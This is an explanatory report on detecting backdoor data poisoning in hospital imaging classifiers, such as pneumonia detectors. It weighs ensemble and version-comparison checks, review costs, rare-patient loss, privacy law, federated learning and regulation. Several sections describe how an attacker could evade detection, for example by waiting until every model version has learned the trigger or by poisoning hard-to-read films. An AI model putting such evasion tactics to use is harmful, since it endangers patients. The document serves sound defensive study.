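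Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that performance monitoring may miss poisoned data that harms only certain patients. They suggest comparing the current model with earlier, validated versions, but say this comparison still needs to be tested against attacks.

### When every version has learned the same backdoor

An earlier version helps only if it has not learned the backdoor. Suppose the hospital updates its pneumonia detector every three months, always keeps the old training data, and compares the three latest versions. The altered films enter the archive in March.

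| Newest version | Versions compared | Versions with the backdoor | Do they disagree on a pneumonia film with the square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | April, January, previous October | April | Yes |
| July | July, April, January | July and April | Yes |
| October | October, July, April | All three | No |

Disagreement could reveal the attack from April until October, but only if the classifier receives films with the square. If the attacker waits until October to use the trigger, no disagreement occurs. An older version can also pass a validation test and still be unsafe.

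The hospital could permanently keep a version from before it accepted data from its current sources, but as that version ages, it will disagree with newer versions more often for legitimate reasons, such as new scanners or treatments. It might be better to use the January version to check the new training films before the April update. That version has not trained on the altered films, so it would act as a held-out member, and its predictions might contradict the films' false labels before anyone used the trigger on a patient. The published tests of MEDLEY and AEGIS do not include this check.

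Using models from different vendors does not solve the problem if the models share training data. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, algorithms and data sources are unlikely to have identical weaknesses. The different data sources matter most in that argument. In their scenario of a poisoned pretrained model, all the models built on it inherit the backdoor.

MEDLEY's guidance for interpreting disagreement can then be misleading. If models with different designs agree with one another but differ from older versions, the paper takes this as a sign of a legitimate change. If one vendor's model differs from the others, it suspects that model. The table applies these rules to a pneumonia film with a white square:

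| What has happened | Current models | Older versions | Interpretation under the rules | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's current model has the backdoor | One says normal, the others pneumonia | Pneumonia | Suspect that vendor | Yes |
| All current models learned from the same poisoned data | All say normal | Pneumonia | Legitimate change | No |
| All current and older models have the backdoor | All say normal | Normal | No disagreement to investigate | No |

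In the second case, the older versions are right, but the rule dismisses them. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking each vendor which datasets and pretrained models it used, and by investigating any sudden change that several related models share. If the vendors will not disclose this, agreement among their products is weak evidence that none has a backdoor.

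## What detection costs a hospital

An ensemble check of a hospital archive takes specialists' time, computing and legal work, and it can remove rare cases from the data. The table covers one check of the X-ray archive, which has 250 altered films among a million. The assumed detector catches 99% of altered films and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist review | About 340 hours | Calculated, at an assumed two minutes per film |
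| Ordinary reading time for a chest film | About 13 to 89 seconds | Measured |
| Alerts from monitoring the model in use | 4,000 a month | Calculated from an assumed disagreement rate |
| Rare patients lost to the filter | Unknown | No measurement on a medical archive |
| Computing | About 90 to 4,100 processor-hours | Calculated from assumed speeds |
| Privacy and legal work | Unknown | No measurement |

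### Reviewing the flagged films

The detector flags about 10,250 films, of which about 250 are poisoned. A radiologist who spends two minutes on each film needs about 340 hours to review them, or more than eight working weeks. The review takes about 83 minutes for each poisoned film found.

Radiologists usually read chest films much faster than this. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, an observational study of 11 radiologists and 18,680 films, reports an average reading time of 14.8 seconds per film without AI software and 13.3 seconds with it. When the software detected an abnormality, the average was about 18.5 seconds whether or not the radiologist could see its result. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after a screening programme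 introduced this kind of software. Films from intensive care take longer. The five readers in *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography* averaged between 51 and 89 seconds on a first reading.

The next table applies these times to three false-positive rates. The highest is roughly what incompatibility clustering produced on small photographs.

| False-positive rate | Films flagged | Hours at 18.5 seconds | Hours at 89 seconds | Hours at two minutes |
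|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 6 | 31 | 42 |
| 1% | 10,250 | 53 | 250 | 340 |
| 7% | 70,200 | 360 | 1,700 | 2,300 |

The measured times come from ordinary diagnosis. Someone checking for poisoned data must also compare the film with its recorded label, look for odd marks and perhaps open the original report. Two minutes may therefore be a reasonable estimate, but it is an assumption.

Other kinds of image take far longer to read. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists reading independently averaged 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per lung-screening CT scan. At that pace, 10,250 flagged scans would take about 1,200 to 2,100 hours.

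Research teams sometimes carry out reviews of this size. In *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, an ensemble selected 24,997 video frames for people to check and correct, though recognising a surgical tool in a frame is probably easier than diagnosing pneumonia.

### How much work a good ranking saves

A hospital can reduce the work by reviewing the most suspicious films first. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank samples by how strongly a model contradicts the label, with a deduction for samples the model finds ambiguous. For a film $x$ with one recorded label $y$, the score is

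$$\Phi = -\ln p(y \mid x) - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose two films are labelled "normal", and the model gives one a 95% probability of pneumonia and the other 60%. Their scores are 2.80 and 0.24, so the radiologist reviews the 95% film first. This order saves time because ambiguous films often need several opinions. Under the procedure, reviewers keep reading a film until one label has more votes than any other, counting the original label as a vote, so one reviewer can confirm a correct label but overturning a wrong one takes at least two.

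The researchers tested the approach on 26,684 chest films, about 12.6% of which had wrong labels. They simulated the reviewers by drawing new labels from estimates of how often experts would choose each label. When an ordinary model ranked the films for review, reaching 90% correct labels took a third as many readings as it did with random selection. They left the deduction for ambiguity out of this test because it made little difference on X-rays. Across their experiments, ranking was up to four times as effective as random selection.

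The saving is real, but reaching 90% correct labels meant fixing only about a fifth of the errors, because about 87% of the labels were correct at the start. A random review of those films would find a wrong label about once in every eight films, compared with one poisoned film in every 4,000 in the X-ray archive.

Bernhardt and colleagues also tried a score that prioritises images on which plausible versions of a model disagree. On ordinary photographs, relabelling the images this score selected improved the final classifier about as much as relabelling those their own score selected, but it corrected clearly fewer labels. This fits the earlier comparison of scores, in which vote entropy was better for finding ambiguous films than for finding false labels.

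*Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for when reviewers can stop checking images. Three experts worked down ranked lists of skin images and stopped after 58 acceptable images in a row. If one image in 20 were bad, a run that long would occur only about 5% of the time. For label errors, the rule reduced the work by an average factor of 12 compared with checking every image.

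The same rule would save little time in a search for poisoned films. If a hospital assumed that one film in 4,000 was poisoned, the reviewer would have to see about 12,000 clean films in a row before stopping, which would take 400 hours at two minutes per film.

A later benchmark suggests that the rankings themselves are less trustworthy. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected 496,377 judgements from 933 medically screened online workers about 16,577 photographs of skin diseases, and concluded that 32% of the labels were clearly wrong. Confident learning, which had found most of the switched labels in CIFAR-10, scored an area under the curve of 0.48 here, slightly worse than guessing. The best method scored 0.58. At most 35% of the 100 images that each method ranked most suspicious had wrong labels, hardly more than in a random selection.

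These photographs cover 114 diagnoses, many of them hard to tell apart, so the task is harder than separating pneumonia from a healthy chest. But the errors are genuine, whereas most tests of label cleaning use errors that researchers added.

### Why disagreement among radiologists limits the models

Even a perfect ensemble would contradict many honest labels. Suppose a share $q$ of radiologists would call a certain film pneumonia, and the archive records the opinion of one of them. An ideal model predicts the majority view, so it contradicts the recorded label with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$. Two radiologists chosen at random disagree about the film with probability $2q(1-q)$. For every value of $q$,

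$$q(1-q) \;\le\; \min(q, 1-q) \;\le\; 2q(1-q)$$

Averaged over all films, the ideal model's rate of contradiction is therefore at least half the radiologists' disagreement rate and at most equal to it. Abtahi and colleagues put the disagreement rate at about 3% to 5% on expert panels. If two radiologists disagree on 4% of films, an ideal model contradicts 2% to 4% of the labels, or 20,000 to 40,000 films in the archive. Adding more ideal members would not reduce that number, even if the vote had to be unanimous, because they would all make the same prediction. Real members also disagree with one another, because each learns the labelling habits of the hospitals it trained on.

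A hospital can get below this floor by flagging only films on which the ensemble members are confident, which the 1% false-positive rate assumed here would already require. An attacker could respond by altering the pneumonia films that radiologists find hardest to read, because the members' predictions on those films would be too uncertain to trigger a flag.

Reviewers may also reject some labels on clean films. If a reviewer rejects the recorded label on 4% of the 10,000 clean films flagged, that adds 400 supposed errors, more than the number of poisoned films. The true figure would probably be higher, because flagged films are harder to read than average. After 340 hours of review, the hospital would have a list of disputed labels and would still need a shared mark or source to identify the attack.

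The result of checking skin image labels can depend heavily on the reviewers. Agreement among the three dermatologists who checked the *CleanPatrick* labels was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one of the 2023 datasets, with 656 images, at least two of the three experts agreed on 43 label errors, but all three agreed on only eight.

### Alerts from a model in use

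Monitoring takes staff time every month. In the earlier example, a hospital network reads 100,000 films a month, and two versions of its classifier disagree on 4,000. Reviewing those at two minutes each takes 133 hours a month, or about 1,600 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job. If 20 of the 4,000 films carry the attacker's square, the reviewer sees one in every 200 films, on average.

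So many false alarms could cause alert fatigue, in which people start dismissing alerts without examining them properly. Breast screening gives some idea of how common computer prompts can become. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, software that marks possible abnormalities placed a median of two marks per exam, and only 22% of 1,832 exams had none. These marks help with diagnosis, so they don't show how clinicians would treat poisoning alerts.

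MEDLEY looks for patterns of disagreement instead of single cases, which could greatly reduce the number of alerts, though Abtahi and colleagues list alert fatigue among its open questions. If the network compared 50 clinics on ten diagnoses each month, and each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be an average of five false alarms a month. Nobody has measured how long each would take to investigate, but it might be hours, because somebody would have to find out whether the clinic had changed its scanner, staff or patients.

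### Patients the filter removes

A rare disease is hard to tell from a labelling mistake because a model mostly learns the common classes first. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) found that the losses of wrongly labelled samples overlap heavily with those of correctly labelled samples from rare classes. *Like Oil and Water* found the same conflict between removing poison and protecting small groups.

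*Robust Medical Image Classification from Noisy Labeled Data* (2022) warns that discarding samples with suspected label errors also removes hard samples that the model needs. It adds that medical datasets usually have fewer wrong labels than image datasets collected from the web, so replacing labels automatically can introduce more errors than it removes.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for training on imperfect labels, using seven medical datasets. Performance fell substantially when there were many label errors or when the errors came from real clinical labelling. Unequal class sizes caused problems for methods that try to select the clean samples. The researchers propose a separate selection threshold for each class, combined with two changes to training, and report that this improved results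 on the datasets with real errors.

Filtering can also harm small groups of patients because of where they are treated. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) points out that a poor scanner in an underfunded clinic may make lesions harder to identify in its images, and that biased decisions may lead to more missed diagnoses in some groups. Wrong labels then cluster in one group. A filter might flag many of that clinic's images, and if the hospital deleted them, patients who already had worse care would also be missing from the data.

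The share of rare patients that an ensemble would remove from a medical archive is unknown. If the X-ray archive contained 200 films of a rare lung disease and the filter flagged 40 of them, it would be flagging those films at 20 times the average rate. This would add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so nobody would notice the problem from that figure.

The 40 films would not be a random fifth. Suppose 50 of the 200 show an unusual early form of the disease, and the filter flags 36 of those but only four of the typical films:

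| Form of the disease | Films before filtering | Films removed | Films left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 150 | 4 | 146 |
| Early | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The final model would be trained on nearly all the typical films but would have little chance to learn the early form, which may be the one doctors most need help recognising. An accuracy test might miss the damage. If a separate test set had 40 patients with the disease and the model detected 70% of them instead of 80%, the difference of four patients could easily be chance. If the hospital filtered the test set as well, it might remove the cases the model gets wrong.

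Protecting these patients takes little time compared with the rest of the review. The hospital can count the flags for each diagnosis and have a specialist check the films for any diagnosis flagged at an unusually high rate. Checking 40 films at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, so 100 such diseases would take about 133 hours.

The specialist should not rely on the image alone, though. Gröger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a melanoma without the usual dark pigment, which reviewers may think is mislabelled. If a label came from a biopsy or a follow-up consultation, they advise against changing it based on how the image looks. In such cases, the specialist needs the patient's records, which the research group may not be allowed to see.

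### Computing

Computing is likely to cost less than the radiologists' time unless the hospital chooses an expensive arrangement. Suppose one graphics processor can train on 100 X-rays a second or make predictions for 300, and each model makes 30 passes over its data. One ordinary training run on the full archive then takes about 83 hours. The table gives the extra processor-hours for three ways of splitting the archive by hospital, excluding the time to train the final model.

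| Each member trains on | Training | Predictions | One check | Four checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 83 | 45 | 129 | 515 |
| A group of five hospitals | 83 | 8 | 92 | 367 |
| The other 49 hospitals | 4,083 | 1 | 4,084 | 16,300 |

At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, one check costs between about $280 and $12,000. Actual speeds depend on the hardware, the network and the image size, but the ratios between the rows would be similar. A hospital that has no suitable processors, or that is not allowed to send films to an outside computing service, would have to buy its own.

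The hospital does not have to repeat everything each time it retrains. Members trained before a new delivery of films, like the January version in the earlier example, can score the whole delivery, provided they have not already learned the backdoor. Fifty existing members can score 50,000 new films in about 2.3 processor-hours. At a 1% false-positive rate, a radiologist then reviews about 500 films, which takes about 17 hours.

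A full check is still useful from time to time, because an attacker may spread the poison over several deliveries. The hospital should store each reviewer's verdict with the film's hash and label. Otherwise, reviewers will have to re-examine many of the same clean films after every full check.

Running several models on each new patient's film also takes little computing. At these speeds, running five models on 100,000 films a month would take less than half an hour of processor time. The hospital would probably spend more on licences for other vendors' products and on connecting them to its systems.

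### Privacy law and the origin of a film

Hospitals often remove identifying details from films before sharing them, which can destroy the provenance that a detector needs. In the United States, one standard method, the safe harbor provision of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) privacy rule, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including places smaller than a state, exact dates linked to a patient, and device serial numbers. An investigator would need those details to discover that 250 altered films came from the same hospital, weekend and scanner.

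Some datasets keep dates but shift them by a different random amount for each patient. This preserves the intervals between one patient's visits, but films taken of different patients on the same weekend no longer share a date. Removing a name from the file also invalidates the original signature, so the hospital has to sign the de-identified version as well.

There are several ways to preserve some of the provenance:

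- The hospital can replace the details with codes, such as "source 17, scanner 3, batch 12", and keep the key. Under HIPAA, it may need an expert to certify that the risk of identifying patients is very small.
- It can share a "limited data set" for research, public health or health care operations, under a signed agreement. This may include dates and towns, but not device serial numbers.
- It can run the source checks itself before it removes anything.

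The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally treats coded records as personal data if somebody can link them to patients. A hospital therefore needs a legal basis for checking them and, because they are health data, must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 9. Abtahi and colleagues point to the provisions on legitimate interests and public health. The public health exception covers the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, which seems to include a search for poisoned training data. However, it depends on supporting EU or national law.

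The paper also argues that privacy law makes attacks harder to detect. Its main example is a group of fake patients who visit clinics with scripted symptoms. To find the group, a hospital would have to compare many patients' visits, and most hospitals avoid such analysis because they fear breaking the rules. But the paper calls the obstacles "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". HIPAA and the GDPR both permit the analysis if the hospital documents its reasons and sets up a formal monitoring procedure.

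Checking old X-rays may be easier to justify than screening patients. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and flagging an X-ray for human review before training does not by itself change anyone's care. A hospital would still need legal advice, and the cost of the advice and paperwork is unknown.

### When nobody can see all the films

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. The films never leave the hospital, which protects patients' privacy but also means that nobody can search all the hospitals' films for a white square.

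The server can limit the influence of extreme changes by using Byzantine-robust aggregation methods, such as taking the median instead of the average. If five hospitals send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 for one parameter, the average is 2.6 but the median is 1.0, so the last hospital has almost no influence. But an attacker who sends 1.1 looks like everyone else, and Abtahi and colleagues consider such methods inadequate against attackers who keep their changes within the normal range.

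A held-out vote could work without moving any films. Each hospital would train one member on its own films and send that member to the other 49, which would use it to check their own labels. Each hospital would make 980,000 predictions, which would take one processor a little under an hour at the speeds assumed above. A typical hospital would have about 200 films to review, which would take less than seven hours. Besides its trained member, each hospital would have to share only the number of flags.

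This proposal has no published test on medical data. A hospital whose managers took part in the attack could report that it had found nothing. A trained model can also reveal something about the patients in its training data, so many federated systems hide each hospital's model from the others. Those systems would have to give up some of that secrecy before the hospitals could vote.

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that privacy protections in the European Health Data Space, which will connect health data across the EU's 27 member states, could delay the detection of poisoning by 12 to 24 months. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt measures to put the system into operation, and the researchers suggest using these measures to require stronger security.

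### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data or on pretrained components, and the article names data poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues state that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices, which is true only in the narrow sense that Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test, a minimum detection rate or an ensemble. A manufacturer could comply in other ways, such as by verifying signatures and controlling who can add data.

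The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to products already under EU safety law, including medical devices. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not replace the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, so manufacturers must satisfy both.

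In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. After an attack, a plan that covers retraining on corrected data might let the manufacturer replace a poisoned model sooner. Afdideh and colleagues note that the guidance is not binding and that the EU has no equivalent procedure.

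The FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, which lists data poisoning among the security threats manufacturers should consider. As in Europe, the guidance does not set a detection rate.

Reporting systems may not reveal an attack that detection misses. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of the FDA's adverse event database that found 943 reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The database collects individual events, so a gradual loss of accuracy is not reportable. A backdoor that caused a few missed pneumonias at each of many hospitals could look like unrelated mistakes.

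### Weighing the cost against an attack

No one has documented how often attackers poison the training data of medical AI systems, or how many patients they harm. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections. The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since hospitals rarely look for poisoning and reporting systems could miss it. Any estimate of the benefit of detection therefore depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

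Suppose a successful backdoor would cause 20 missed pneumonias a month and go unnoticed for nine months, causing 180 in total. A check that stopped 90% of such attacks would prevent 162 missed diagnoses if an attack occurred. With a 5% chance of an attack in a given year, one check a year would prevent about eight missed diagnoses on average. If the chance were one in 1,000, the average would be 0.16. In either case, the radiologists would spend 340 hours on the review, enough time to read about 83,000 ordinary chest films.

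The harm also depends on the kind of attack. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. The wrong labels were a small share of all the images, and accuracy for the affected group mostly recovered because the model learned the correct signs of disease from the other patients. This result is reassuring about crude attacks on a demographic group, but it doesn't extend to the white-square attack.

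The same review would also correct honest mistakes, which benefits patients even if nobody attacks the archive. Bernhardt and colleagues raised a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 64.1% to as much as 70.9% by relabelling about a third of a training set in which 30% of the labels were wrong. A hospital with far fewer errors should expect a smaller gain. Bernhardt and colleagues also recommend cleaning the test data before the training data, since wrong test labels can make the worse of two models look better. Checking the test films first would take fewer hours and give the hospital a more reliable set for judging any later filter.
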